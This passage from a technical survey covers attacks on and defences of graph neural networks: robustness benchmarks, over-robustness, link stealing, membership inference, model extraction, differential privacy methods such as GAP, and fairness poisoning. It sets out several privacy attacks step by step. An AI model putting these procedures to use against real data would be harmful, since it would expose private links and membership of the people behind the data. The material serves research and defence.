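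Defences are harder to judge on heterophilous graphs. GNNGuard, for example, had a misclassification rate of zero on Chameleon only because it deleted every edge. RUNG kept the rate below 3% on both Chameleon and Squirrel when the attacker changed one edge after training, but its rate rose to as much as 20.53% on Squirrel when the attacker poisoned the graph.

The paper interprets low misclassification rates in two incompatible ways. The main text takes them as evidence that defences work better on heterophilous graphs, but an appendix describes a fall in the rate for the defence GRAND, from 19.05% on homophilous graphs to 3.33% on heterophilous ones, as a sharp deterioration. Either interpretation could be right, because a model will change few predictions whether it has learned to use genuine links well or hardly uses links at all. Comparing the model's accuracy with that of a network that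 ignores edges would help to distinguish these two cases.

On the arXiv citation graph, which has 169,343 nodes, only the baseline, PR-BCD and SGA finished within the 120-hour limit. FGA and PGD ran out of memory. Nettack took about 21 minutes per target to choose one edge, while SGA took about half a second.

SGA was the strongest of the three that finished. With one change, it flipped 36.67% of targets for the graph convolutional network, compared with 23.33% for PR-BCD and 16.00% for the baseline. Geisler and colleagues found the opposite order on the same graph in 2021, with PR-BCD far ahead. Their version of PR-BCD attacked the victim directly, whereas the 2026 version attacked a surrogate. An attack's rank depends on the threat model, though access to the victim may not explain the whole reversal because the budgets and targets also differed.

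### Attackers who don't know the defence

On homophilous graphs, GNNGuard's average misclassification rate was 5.46% with one change and 17.61% with five. Ngo and colleagues left out attacks tailored to each defence because they wanted to study a practical situation in which neither side knows the other's method.

Testing a defence against attackers who don't know about it is reasonable for some questions. A fraudster may not know which model a bank uses, and the bank may want to know how it would fare against standard attacks. But the results can change once someone publishes or guesses the defence. Zheng and colleagues kept attackers ignorant of the defence, yet they cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. In adaptive tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, GNNGuard showed no clear advantage over an undefended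 network.

The 2026 defence scores therefore understate the worst case. A rate of 5% means that this set of attacks flipped 5% of the targets on average, but changing different edges may flip some of the other 95%. The benchmark's existing attacks could also flip more targets if combined. On Cora with one change, Nettack flipped 51 of GNNGuard's 750 targets and SGA flipped 63. If these were all different targets, an attacker who could try both attacks would flip 114, or 15.2%. Counting a target as lost when any of the attacks succeeds would bring the score closer to the worst case without requiring a new attack.

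### When the right answer changes

All of these tests count a changed prediction as a mistake, even though altering enough links can change the correct answer. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) measured how often the correct answer changes and how often models then wrongly keep their old prediction.

Nobody can check this directly on Cora, so the team generated graphs by a known process. Each node is assigned to one of two classes at random, with equal probability. Its 21 features vary randomly around the mean for its class, μ for one and −μ for the other. The node then links to each existing node with probability p = 0.63% if they share a class and q = 0.15% if they don't. With 1,000 nodes, this gives an average of about three links per node within its class and fewer than one outside it, similar to Cora.

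Because the recipe is known, one can calculate which class is more likely for a new node. This calculation is the Bayes classifier, and no other method can be more accurate on average. When the two classes are about the same size, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first class is roughly

(n₁ − n₀) log(p/q) + 2μ·x/σ²

where n₁ and n₀ are the node's links to each class, x is its features and σ is the spread of the features around their mean. Each link is worth log(4.2), or about 1.4. If the class means are one standard deviation apart, the features add about 0.5 on average. A node with three links to its own class and one to the other therefore scores about 2 × 1.4 + 0.5, or 3.4 before rounding. Three added links to the other class lower this to −0.9, and the other class is now the better answer.

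Gosch and colleagues used the Bayes classifier g as the reference for a model f. In both of their definitions, f and g agree on the original graph G, and the attacker changes it to G′:

- G′ is an adversarial example if g(G′) = g(G) but f(G′) ≠ g(G). The right answer stays the same and the model changes its prediction.
- G′ is an over-robust example if g(G′) ≠ g(G) but f(G′) = g(G). The right answer changes and the model keeps its old prediction.

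They first measured how often attacks within ordinary budgets change a node's correct class. The table shows the percentage of nodes whose correct class changed when they linked each node to others of the opposite class. K is the distance between the class means in standard deviations, so a larger K makes the features more informative. From features alone, the Bayes classifier is 68.4% accurate at K = 1 and 99.3% at K = 5.

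| Edges added per node | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 66.6 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| The node's degree | 55.4 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| The node's degree plus 2 | 99.4 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The last row uses the budget from the original Nettack experiments, which can change the right answer for almost every node on these synthetic graphs with K = 1. A budget of one edge is much less likely to do so, which supports the 2026 benchmark's emphasis on single changes. But the benchmark also allows up to five changes on nodes with one or two links, where a changed prediction may be correct.

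Over-robustness is the share of a model's measured robustness that lies beyond the point where the right answer changes. To measure it, the team counted how many changes the model withstands at each node, divided by the node's degree, and averaged the results over nodes to get R. They calculated R′ the same way, but stopped each count where the right answer changes. Over-robustness is then 1 − R′/R. With K = 0.5 and a budget equal to each node's degree, it was 30.3% for a graph convolutional network.

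That figure comes from a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to nodes of the other class whose features are closest to its own. These links change the target's correct class but are unlikely to change the GNN's prediction. Under Nettack, over-robustness fell to 11.4%. Gosch and colleagues also found that semantic change (a change in the correct class) hardly affects the ranking of models if the attack is strong, but can alter it considerably if the attack is weak. This is another reason to compare defences using the strongest available attack.

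Part of the problem is that a GNN normally uses the features of a node's neighbours, but not their known labels, when it makes a prediction. Adding label propagation reduced over-robustness under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy, and often increased resistance to adversarial examples as well. The paper also proves that, for a single new node, a model can be as accurate as possible and have neither kind of failure, because the Bayes classifier is such a model. The proof doesn't show that an ordinary GNN can learn to behave like the Bayes classifier.

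On real data, there is only indirect evidence that models are over-robust, meaning that they keep a prediction after the right answer has changed. In Cora-ML, half of the nodes with a single link kept their predicted class after more than ten links to another class were added. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most stable predictions are over-robust, but they can't calculate where the right answer changes without knowing how the data were generated. The same doubt applies to certificates with large budgets. A network that ignores edges is the extreme case, because its predictions stay the same however the links change.

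Whether the right answer changes also depends on what the attacker does. The Bayes classifier treats every link as though it were generated by the same process as the genuine ones. If a criminal takes over an honest account and starts dealing with other criminals, the account's class has changed, and a good model should change its prediction. But a fraudster who befriends honest people is still a fraudster, however many links they add, so the model should keep its prediction.

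## Privacy attacks and protections

A privacy attacker doesn't need to change any predictions. They query a model and use its answers to work out facts about the data behind it. Suppose a bank lets partner firms query its fraud model. The bank never publishes its customers' payments, but every prediction depends on them. Five kinds of information can leak:

- Membership: whether a node was in the training data. Yıldırım and Khosla (2026), in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, imagine a social network that trains a model on users it has privately flagged as vulnerable. Learning that somebody was in the training data then reveals the flag.
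- Links: whether two nodes are connected, for instance because one account has paid another.
- Attributes and labels: a hidden feature or class of a node, such as a person's diagnosis.
- Structure: the pattern of links across a network, which shows who its most central members are and which groups they form.
- The model itself: a working copy of something the owner may have paid a lot to train.

Most of the attacks below are black-box and use the class probabilities that the model returns.

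### Stealing links

Message passing mixes the representations of linked nodes, so their predictions tend to be alike. He, Jia and colleagues (2021) turned this into an attack in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*. Its simplest form has three steps:

1. Query the model for two nodes and record the class probabilities for each.
2. Calculate the distance between the two lists of probabilities.
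3. Infer a link if the distance is below a threshold.

Suppose a model with three classes returns probabilities of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) for node u and (0.75, 0.20, 0.05) for node v. The absolute differences add up to 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.10. This is below the attacker's threshold of 0.3, so the attacker infers a link. A third node with probabilities of (0.10, 0.20, 0.70) is at a distance of 1.40 from u, so the attacker infers no link between them.

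Fu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, ran a link-stealing attack of this kind on a graph convolutional network trained on Cora. The attack correctly classified 84.86% of a test set of 500 linked and 500 unlinked pairs. In real graphs, unlinked pairs far outnumber linked ones. If the attack had the same error rate on all 3.7 million pairs in Cora, it would find about 4,600 of the 5,429 links, but it would also report roughly 550,000 links that don't exist. An attacker does better by reporting only the closest pairs as links.

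### Measuring influence

Similar predictions are indirect evidence of a link, because two papers on the same subject look alike even if neither cites the other. LinkTeller, which Wu, Long and colleagues published in 2022, looks for the effect of the link itself. It assumes that one party holds the node features and another holds the links. The first party sends features to the second and gets predictions back, which is enough to recover links:

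1. Send the original features and record every node's output.
2. Change the features of one node v slightly and send everything again.
3. Divide the change in another node's output by the size of the change to v. The result is v's influence on that node.
4. Repeat for the other nodes, rank all pairs by influence and report the highest as links. The attacker estimates how many to report from how dense the graph is likely to be.

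In the averaging example from the first section, a node with a score of 0.2 and one neighbour with a score of 1 had an average of 0.6. Raising the neighbour's score by 0.1 raises the average by 0.05, to 0.65, so the neighbour's influence is 0.5. Changing an unconnected node has no effect. In a two-layer network, a change also affects nodes two steps away, though usually less.

### Reconstructing a network

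Fu and colleagues extended both ideas from single links to whole networks. Their attacker knows the nodes, their features and the number of links K in the target, and names the K most likely pairs. One attack ranks pairs by the similarity of their predictions, another uses a trained classifier, and a third uses influence, which it measures by altering a node's neighbourhood. The leakage score is

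(links in both the real and the guessed network) / (links in either)

If the real network has 100 links and 60 of the attacker's 100 guesses are right, the score is 60/140, or 43%.

The attacks targeted samples of 100 nodes. Against a graph convolutional network on Cora, the similarity attack scored 28.10%, meaning about 42% of its guesses were right. The influence attack scored 100%, so it recovered every link. On the whole of Cora, the similarity attack's score fell to 10.8%, or about one correct guess in five, while the influence attack's stayed at 100%. Fu and colleagues could use that full reconstruction to identify Cora's communities and its 100 best-connected nodes exactly.

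These results assume that the attacker can make unlimited queries and knows the exact number of links. Fu and colleagues argue that such counts are often public for big social networks, but a count for one small group of people would be harder to find. The perfect scores also require the attacker to be able to change the input. A service that accepts only the name of an existing customer would be open to the similarity attack but not to the influence attack in this form.

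### Membership inference

A model is often more confident about nodes it was trained on. Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021) exploited this in *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*. The attacker doesn't know which nodes the victim was trained on, so they build a model of their own for which they do know:

1. Collect a graph similar to the victim's training data and split its nodes into two sets.
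2. Train a GNN, called the shadow model, on the first set.
3. Query the shadow model for nodes from both sets and record its probabilities.
4. Train a classifier to tell from the probabilities whether a node was in the first set.
5. Apply that classifier to the victim's answers.

One weakness of this approach is that some nodes are easy. A model may be 90% confident about a typical paper on neural networks whether or not that paper was in its training data. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, therefore compare the victim with several shadow models on the same node. In the version for independent data, called BASE, the odds that the node was a member are

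λ/(1 − λ) × p/p̄

where λ is the share of members the attacker expects, p is the probability that the victim gives the node's true class, and p̄ is the shadow models' average. With λ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and p̄ = 0.6, the odds are 1.5 and the probability of membership is 60%. If p̄ is 0.88, the probability is barely above one half, because the node is easy for any model.

On a graph, a training node affects the model's loss on its neighbours as well as on itself. Lassila and colleagues derived the best possible rule for deciding whether a node was in the training set, which adds the change in the neighbours' losses to the loss on the node itself. An exact calculation would have to average over every possible combination of other training nodes, so their practical attack, G-BASE, samples a few.

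They tested the attacks on six graphs, with ten victim models for each. The table gives results with eight shadow models. The first number is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), on which random guessing scores about 50. The second is the percentage of members that the attack identifies when it wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members. LiRA is an earlier attack for independent data.

| Attack | Cora, graph convolutional network | PubMed, GraphSAGE | Flickr, graph convolutional network |
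| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow classifier | 69.11 / 3.13 | 49.89 / 0.97 | 50.04 / 1.03 |
| LiRA | 81.86 / 8.21 | 53.08 / 1.16 | 51.41 / 1.07 |
| BASE | 81.48 / 15.66 | 57.20 / 2.85 | 56.22 / 1.97 |
| G-BASE | 77.37 / 8.42 | 62.96 / 5.22 | 60.46 / 2.97 |

On PubMed and Flickr, the older classifier did no better than guessing, so an owner who relied on it would have concluded that nothing leaked. G-BASE found a small leak. On Cora, G-BASE did worse than BASE, so using the neighbours doesn't always help. With 128 shadow models, LiRA beat both on Cora, identifying 35.52% of members at the same false-positive rate, but few attackers could train that many models on a large graph. All of these attacks also assume that the attacker knows the full graph from which the victim's training data came, including the labels. That assumption fits an audit better than an attack by a typical outsider.

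### How the training graph affects membership risk

*Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (Khosla, January 2026) examines two choices that membership-inference studies usually leave fixed: how the model's owner selects training nodes, and which links the model can use when the attacker queries it. Random sampling gives every node the same chance of selection, while snowball sampling starts from a few nodes and repeatedly adds some of their neighbours.

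The experiments covered three GNNs on Cora, PubMed and the heterophilous graph Chameleon. Instead of using a shadow model, Khosla gave the attacker the true membership of between 10% and 80% of nodes, which makes the attack look stronger than it would be without that information. Khosla measured membership advantage, which is the attack's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate at the best threshold, and ranges from 0 for a useless attack to 1 for a perfect one. The table shows the results on Cora when the owner trained on 10% of the nodes and the attacker knew the membership of 10%.

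| Links available at the query | Graph convolutional network, random | Graph convolutional network, snowball | GraphSAGE, random | GraphSAGE, snowball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All except those between members and non-members | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| All | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| None | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

For the graph convolutional network with random sampling, adding the links between members and non-members cut the attacker's advantage from 0.76 to 0.24. With these links, message passing mixes the two groups, which makes their predictions harder to tell apart. For GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own representation separate, the advantage fell only from 0.66 to 0.59.

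Leaving out exactly the links between members and non-members, as in the first row, requires knowing who the members are. The row therefore fits a service that answers from its own stored graphs better than it fits an attacker who supplies the links.

A larger gap between training and test accuracy did not mean more membership leakage here, although developers often treat that gap as a warning sign. Without links, the graph convolutional network's accuracy was 37.2% lower on test nodes than on training nodes, compared with 21.2% in the first row, yet the attack did worse. Training on more data reduced the risk. With half the nodes in training, the 0.76 in the first row fell to 0.27. Snowball sampling generally increased leakage, although the table contains exceptions.

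### Copying the model

In model extraction, the attacker submits many nodes to a target model and trains their own GNN to reproduce its predictions. An attacker who doesn't know the links between those nodes has to construct some, for example by connecting nodes with similar features. *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) sorted attackers into seven types by what they know about the nodes and links. In its experiments, the copied models gave the same prediction as the target model on 84% to 89% of inputs.

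A copied model can help with other attacks. The attacker can use it as a surrogate, calculating gradients on it to find harmful edges without querying the victim model again. The protections discussed below limit what a model reveals about individual people or links, but they don't stop anyone from copying its general behaviour.

### Models with features from language models

Features from language models often helped GNNs withstand poisoning, but they seem to make privacy worse. In *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, He, Wen and colleagues (August 2026) combined six ways of turning text into features with seven GNNs to create 42 victim models. They compared these with models that used simple word features, on graphs of papers, products and social-media users.

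The audit used six black-box attacks. Two compared predictions to find links, two inferred membership, and one guessed a node's label by a majority vote over its neighbours' labels. The last connected a new node to the target and read the model's prediction for the new node, which included information from the target because of message passing. An attacker can similarly use homophily to guess attributes, such as political views when friends tend to share them.

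Language-model features raised accuracy on every graph in the main tests. A graph convolutional network improved from 80.8% to as much as 84.8% on Cora, and from 55.4% to as much as 72.3% on a set of papers from 2023. He et al. report that models with these features also leaked more labels and membership information than those with simple features, and generally more links. In their analysis of the 2023 papers, features from the language model Linq brought the representations of linked papers closer together and pushed those of unlinked papers further apart. The gap in confidence between training nodes and other nodes also grew.

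Some of this leakage is hard to separate from the model's usefulness. A model that classifies papers better also predicts hidden labels better. Papers that cite each other tend to have similar texts, so an attacker who already has the texts could guess some links without querying the model. The increase in attack success may therefore overstate what the model reveals.

The audit also tested defences that add random noise to the features, links or labels before training. These weakened the attacks to varying degrees, but noise in the features significantly reduced accuracy, and noise in the links also gave a poor trade-off between protection and accuracy.

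### Differential privacy for edges and nodes

Differential privacy limits how much any attacker can learn, including from attacks that nobody has invented yet. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two neighbouring graphs G and G′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(G′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The meaning of "neighbouring" determines what the definition protects:

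- In edge-level privacy, G and G′ differ in one edge.
- In node-level privacy, G and G′ differ in one node, together with its features, its label and all its edges.

Edge-level privacy can hide whether two people are friends, but it does little to hide that someone has hundreds of friends. If changing one edge causes a privacy loss of at most ε, changing 100 edges can cause a loss of up to 100ε. Node-level privacy protects all of a person's data, including their edges, but is much harder to achieve.

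The privacy guarantee is much weaker when ε is large. Ignoring δ, an outcome can be at most about 11% more likely with an edge than without it at ε = 0.1, but almost 1,100 times as likely at ε = 7.

EdgeRand, a defence that Wu, Long and colleagues proposed alongside LinkTeller, shows how weak protection at ε = 7 can be. Before training, it randomly flips some pairs of nodes between linked and unlinked. Standard randomised response flips each pair with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.09% at ε = 7. On Cora, that adds about 3,300 false links and removes about five of the 5,429 real ones. In a sample of 100 nodes, it adds four or five false links. An influence attack on the trained model should therefore still recover nearly all the real links, and it did in a test by Fu and colleagues.

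### GAP

Instead of altering the graph, GAP adds noise to the sums that message passing computes. Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues introduced it in *GAP* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Train an encoder that ignores the links and turns each node's features into a short vector.
2. Normalise every vector to length 1.
3. For each node, add up its neighbours' vectors.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the sums.
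5. Normalise the noisy sums and repeat steps 3 and 4, once for each further hop.
6. Train a classifier on the stored results.

The classifier uses the links only through the noisy sums, so training it causes no further loss of edge-level privacy. Later predictions on the same graph cause no further loss either, because they reuse the stored sums.

The amount of noise depends on how much one edge can change the sums. A directed edge from v to u adds v's vector, which has length 1, to u's sum. Removing the edge changes only that sum, so all the sums together change by at most 1. An undirected edge counts as two directed edges, so removing it changes two sums, and the limit is √(1² + 1²) = √2.

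A node with at most D outgoing edges contributes to the sums of at most D other nodes. Removing it changes each of those by at most 1, and the total distance is at most

√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √D

The noise must grow in proportion. For D = 100, node-level privacy needs ten times as much noise as privacy for one directed edge. The owner must also limit the number of edges per node, and must add noise when training the encoder and classifier because both learn from the node's features and label.

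Each hop uses the links again and costs more privacy. For K hops and one directed edge, the total is

ε = K/(2σ²) + √(2K ln(1/δ))/σ

With two hops and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 7 requires noise with σ ≈ 1.1, and ε = 1 requires σ ≈ 6.9. If each vector has 16 numbers, noise with σ = 1.1 has a typical length of √16 × 1.1 = 4.4. The average paper in Cora has about four links, so the sum of its neighbours' vectors has a length of about 4 at most. Even at ε = 7, then, the noise is as large as the signal. The noise should matter much less for a node with hundreds of similar neighbours.

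### The cost in accuracy

Fu and colleagues compared six edge-private methods at ε = 7, which they chose as the best balance between privacy and accuracy. The table gives the leakage score under two of their attacks and the model's accuracy on Cora, all in percent. The last row is their own method, PGR, which has no ε.

| Method | What it does | Similarity attack | Influence attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
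| None | Ordinary training | 28.10 | 100.00 | 83.38 |
| EdgeRand | Flips pairs at random | 25.52 | 96.22 | 74.04 |
| LapEdge | Adds noise to the adjacency matrix | 26.11 | 72.24 | 61.63 |
| Eclipse | Adds noise to a low-rank approximation | 18.58 | 29.50 | 72.45 |
| LPGNet | Adds noise to each node's link counts per cluster | 24.67 | 17.12 | 70.13 |
| PrivGraph | Rebuilds the graph from noisy communities | 2.94 | 13.38 | 43.88 |
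| GAP | Adds noise to the sums | 4.63 | 1.47 | 59.45 |
| PGR | Trains on a graph with none of the real links | 3.01 | 0.81 | 83.38 |

GAP almost stopped both attacks, but it lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points. Fu and colleagues compare the result to guessing between two classes, but Cora has seven, so the model had clearly learned something. A network that ignores the links is a more useful comparison, since it reveals nothing about them. Gosch and colleagues measured 67.78% accuracy for such a network on Cora, with different training data. If it did about as well in Fu and colleagues' setup, GAP would be less accurate than a network that uses no links.

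In this test, GAP lost accuracy even on Emory, a university social network where the average node has about 166 links. Its accuracy was 67.97%, against 90.68% without protection. Noise in the sums is unlikely to explain so large a loss, so the comparison may understate how accurate GAP can be.

PGR uses the same two-level optimisation as Metattack, but to improve the model. It starts with a graph that has no links. At each step, it takes a gradient through one step of training and adds the link that most improves the model, choosing only among pairs of nodes that are not linked in the real graph. The new graph gave about the same accuracy with 30% of the original number of links on Citeseer and 3% on Emory.

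PGR reduced accuracy by at most 0.87% in the main tests, though the maximum given in the paper's introduction is 0.1%. Fu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker first guesses the artificial links, rules out those pairs and then guesses the real links. This raised the leakage score by at most 0.4 percentage points.

PGR has no formal privacy guarantee, so a better attack could still succeed. It chooses its links so that the new model reproduces the predictions of one trained on the private graph, and those predictions depend on the private links. The link-stealing attack on pairs from Cora was still right 66.10% of the time, down from 84.86%. Some of that accuracy may come from features alone, since similar papers often cite each other. Fu and colleagues also offer a version with edge-level privacy that replaces the original model's predictions with those of a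 differentially private model.

### Why a membership attack doesn't measure ε

When data points are independent, a membership attack can test a claim of differential privacy. With δ = 0, differential privacy limits the attack's true-positive rate to e^ε times its false-positive rate. On PubMed, G-BASE identified 5.22% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. If the data points were independent, those rates would show that ε is at least ln 5.22, or about 1.65.

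This calculation assumes that members and non-members are exchangeable, meaning that swapping one for the other would leave the data equally probable. Under this assumption, the attack can succeed only because of what the model learned. Khosla proved that the assumption can fail on graphs. If a training graph contains only links between training nodes, replacing one node with a non-member changes the neighbourhoods of other nodes, and the swapped data no longer fit the graph.

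In snowball sampling, for example, a person who is not a starting node can enter the sample only through a contact who is already in it. An attacker who knows the rest of the sample, and sees that it contains none of a person's contacts, can rule that person out without querying the model. Well-connected people are also more likely to be in the sample. An attack can therefore succeed against a model with a very small ε. The training algorithm still satisfies its privacy guarantee, but the attack's success no longer measures that guarantee.

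Yıldırım and Khosla published their alternative, Bayesian Membership Privacy, in June 2026. It limits what the attacker believes after seeing the model. For every node and every possible output w, it requires

e^(−ε_L) ≤ Pr(member | w)/Pr(non-member | w) ≤ e^(ε_R)

The ratio in the middle equals the odds of membership before the attacker sees the model, multiplied by the strength of the evidence from the model. If that evidence is three times as likely for a member as for a non-member, a hub with an 80% chance of selection goes from odds of 4 to 12, or a 92% probability of membership. The same evidence raises the probability for a node with a 5% chance of selection to 14%, so the attacker can be confident only about the hub.

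The two limits are separate because being in the data and being absent from it aren't always equally sensitive. An owner worried only about members being exposed can ignore ε_L. Yıldırım and Khosla also show how to estimate the limits from the error rates of membership attacks, accounting for each node's chance of selection.

Under this definition, no training method can reduce ε_R below a minimum set by how the owner selects the data. With a hub at 80%, ε_R must be at least ln 4, or about 1.39, even if the owner releases nothing about the model.

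### Deleting data from a trained model

A customer may ask a bank to delete their data after the bank has trained a model on it. Deleting the record does not remove its effect on the model's weights. Retraining from scratch does, but it can take a lot of computation, so researchers look for methods that need less, which they call graph unlearning.

GraphEraser, from *Graph Unlearning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), splits the training graph into parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. To delete a node or link, the owner retrains only the model for the affected part. Like the partition-and-vote certificates, this design cuts links that the models could have used, so GraphEraser splits the graph in a way meant to keep closely connected nodes together. Other methods keep a single model and estimate how its weights would have differed without the deleted data. These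 methods are faster, but the estimate may leave traces of that data in the model.

*Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such traces to recover deleted links. The attacker knows part of the graph and can query the model only after the deletion. Ordinary link stealing works poorly here because predictions for two nodes show a different level of similarity if their link was deleted than if it remains. The paper's attack, TrendAttack, also uses the model's confidence, which tends to drop sharply at nodes next to a deleted link. It uses this drop to find likely endpoints and then applies a separate similarity threshold to them. On four datasets, it recovered deleted links significantly better than existing attacks.

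Full retraining gives a baseline for judging these results. A model retrained without a link contains no trace of it, so any remaining attack success must come from the features and the rest of the graph. Even retraining doesn't protect against an attacker who saved the model's predictions before the deletion, because the nodes whose predictions change most are likely to be near the deleted link.

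## Fairness, and attacks that increase bias

The message passing that exposes private links can also make a model unfair. People often befriend others of their own region, age or ethnicity, so a prediction that draws on somebody's friends may depend heavily on that person's group. This can happen even if the model's owner has removed the attribute that defines the group from the features. Researchers call such an attribute, for example gender or race, a sensitive attribute.

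In the formulas below, y is a person's true label and ŷ is the model's prediction. Each is 1 if favourable and 0 if not. The sensitive attribute s is 0 for one group and 1 for the other.

### Four definitions of fairness

The statistical parity difference compares how often the two groups receive the favourable prediction:

SPD = P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)

If a lender's model approves 60 of 100 applicants in group 0 and 45 of 100 in group 1, the statistical parity difference (SPD) is 0.15. Most papers report only its size, but *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Hussain, Cao and colleagues, 2022) keeps the sign, so readers can see which group is worse off.

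Part of the gap may come from the true labels. If 50 applicants in group 0 and 40 in group 1 would repay a loan, a perfect model would approve exactly those people and still have an SPD of 0.10. The equal opportunity difference therefore counts only people whose true label is favourable:

EOD = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)

If the lender's model approves 45 of the 50 and 30 of the 40, the EOD is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, while a perfect model would have an EOD of zero.

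Both measures compare group averages, so they can miss unfairness between two particular people. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar predictions:

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ K × d(u, v) for every pair u, v

Here p is the predicted probability, d measures how much two people differ in relevant ways, and K is a constant. Choosing d is the hard part. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, use a simpler measure. They subtract from each person's probability the average for the k most similar people, then add up the differences. Positive and negative differences can therefore cancel. If two nearly identical applicants get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their differences are 0.8 and −0.8, and the measure is zero.

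Counterfactual fairness asks whether a person would have received the same prediction as a member of the other group:

ŷᵤ(s ← 0) = ŷᵤ(s ← 1)

This is hard to check on a graph because someone who had grown up in another region would probably also have different friends, and there is no record of who they would be.

### How message passing amplifies bias

Suppose each person has a score from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0.2 in group 0 and −0.2 in group 1, and the model approves everyone who scores above zero. It approves 58% of group 0 and 42% of group 1, a gap of 16 percentage points.

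If each score is replaced with the average of the person's own score and those of 15 neighbours from the same group, the group averages stay at 0.2 and −0.2, but most individual differences cancel out and the standard deviation falls to 0.25. The model then approves 79% of group 0 and 21% of group 1, a gap of 58 points. If four of the 16 scores come from the other group, the gap is 31 points, and if eight do, it disappears.

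Real networks can be close to the segregated case. Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, examined Pokec-n, a sample of a Slovak social network in which the sensitive attribute is the user's region. Users had 16.53 links on average, only 0.73 of them to the other region, and 69% of users had no such link. But segregation only amplifies an existing difference. On this graph, an ordinary graph convolutional network that predicted users' field of work had a parity gap of just 3.75 points.

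Pérez-Peralta and colleagues describe the same effect as heat spreading through a network. Differences between neighbours fade quickly, while differences between two groups with few links between them fade slowly, so they make up more and more of what remains. One of their remedies adds a term to each smoothing step:

change in x = −Δx − γz(zᵀx)

The vector x holds the nodes' values, and the matrix Δ smooths differences between neighbours. The vector z has positive entries for one group and negative ones for the other, scaled so that zᵀx is proportional to the difference between the two group averages. The second term reduces that difference at a rate set by γ.

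Equal averages don't guarantee equal approval rates, as Pérez-Peralta and colleagues acknowledge. If the model gives everyone in one group a probability of 0.5, and gives half of the other group 0.9 and the other half 0.1, both groups average 0.5. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model approves all of the first group and only half of the second.

### FairGNN, NIFTY and EDITS

FairGNN, which Dai and Wang introduced in 2021, trains the GNN against an adversary, a second network that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the GNN's representations. The GNN tries to minimise

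L_task − βL_adv + α|Cov(ŝ, ŷ)|

L_task is the ordinary classification loss and L_adv is the adversary's loss. The adversary adjusts its parameters to lower L_adv, and the GNN adjusts its representations to raise it. The last term penalises covariance between the predictions and the sensitive attribute, and α and β are weights. Few model owners know the attribute for everyone, so another network estimates it as ŝ. If the adversary fails, that is only weak evidence that the attribute has been removed from the representations, because a stronger adversary might still find it.

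NIFTY (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) aims at counterfactual fairness. It makes altered copies of the graph by flipping nodes' sensitive attributes and slightly changing other features and edges. It then minimises

(1 − λ)L_task + λD(h, h′)

where D is the distance between a node's representation h in one version of the graph and its representation h′ in another. Wo and colleagues object that flipping the attribute alone assumes that it has no influence on anything else. A user who keeps all their old friends after "moving" to another region may resemble nobody in the data.

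EDITS (Dong and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the features and links in the data before training instead of changing the model, so it works with any GNN. It aims to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the groups. For single numbers, this is the average gap between values at matching positions after both groups are sorted. If one group has scores of 0.2 and 0.6 and the other has 0.4 and 0.8, the distance is 0.2.

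In tests by Wo and colleagues on Pokec-n, NIFTY reduced the graph convolutional network's parity gap from 3.75 to 1.22 points and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. FairGNN's gap was 3.29 points, with a standard deviation almost as large. With a graph isomorphism network instead, neither method reduced the gap. EDITS ran out of memory.

### Attacks that leave accuracy unchanged

A fairness attack tries to widen the gap between groups while keeping accuracy normal. In the lender's case, the model approves 45 people in group 1, of whom 30 would repay and 15 would not. Suppose an attacker turns ten of these approvals into rejections, five for people who would repay and five for people who would not. This adds five errors and corrects five others, so accuracy stays at 77.5%. But the model now approves only 35 people in group 1. The parity gap rises from 0.15 to 0.25, and the equal opportunity difference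 rises from 0.15 to 0.275.

Hussain and colleagues rewrote the SPD in a way that shows which errors an attacker needs:

SPD = (FP₀ − FN₀)/n₀ − (FP₁ − FN₁)/n₁ + (gap in the true labels)

FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives in each group, and n is the group's size. Before the attack, the sum for the lender is 0.10 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. After the attack, group 1 has five fewer false positives and five more false negatives, so the sum is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25.

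Their poisoning attack uses links to produce such errors:

1. Train a surrogate model on the known labels and use it to predict the rest.
2. Pick random people in group 1 with favourable labels and random people in group 0 with unfavourable ones.
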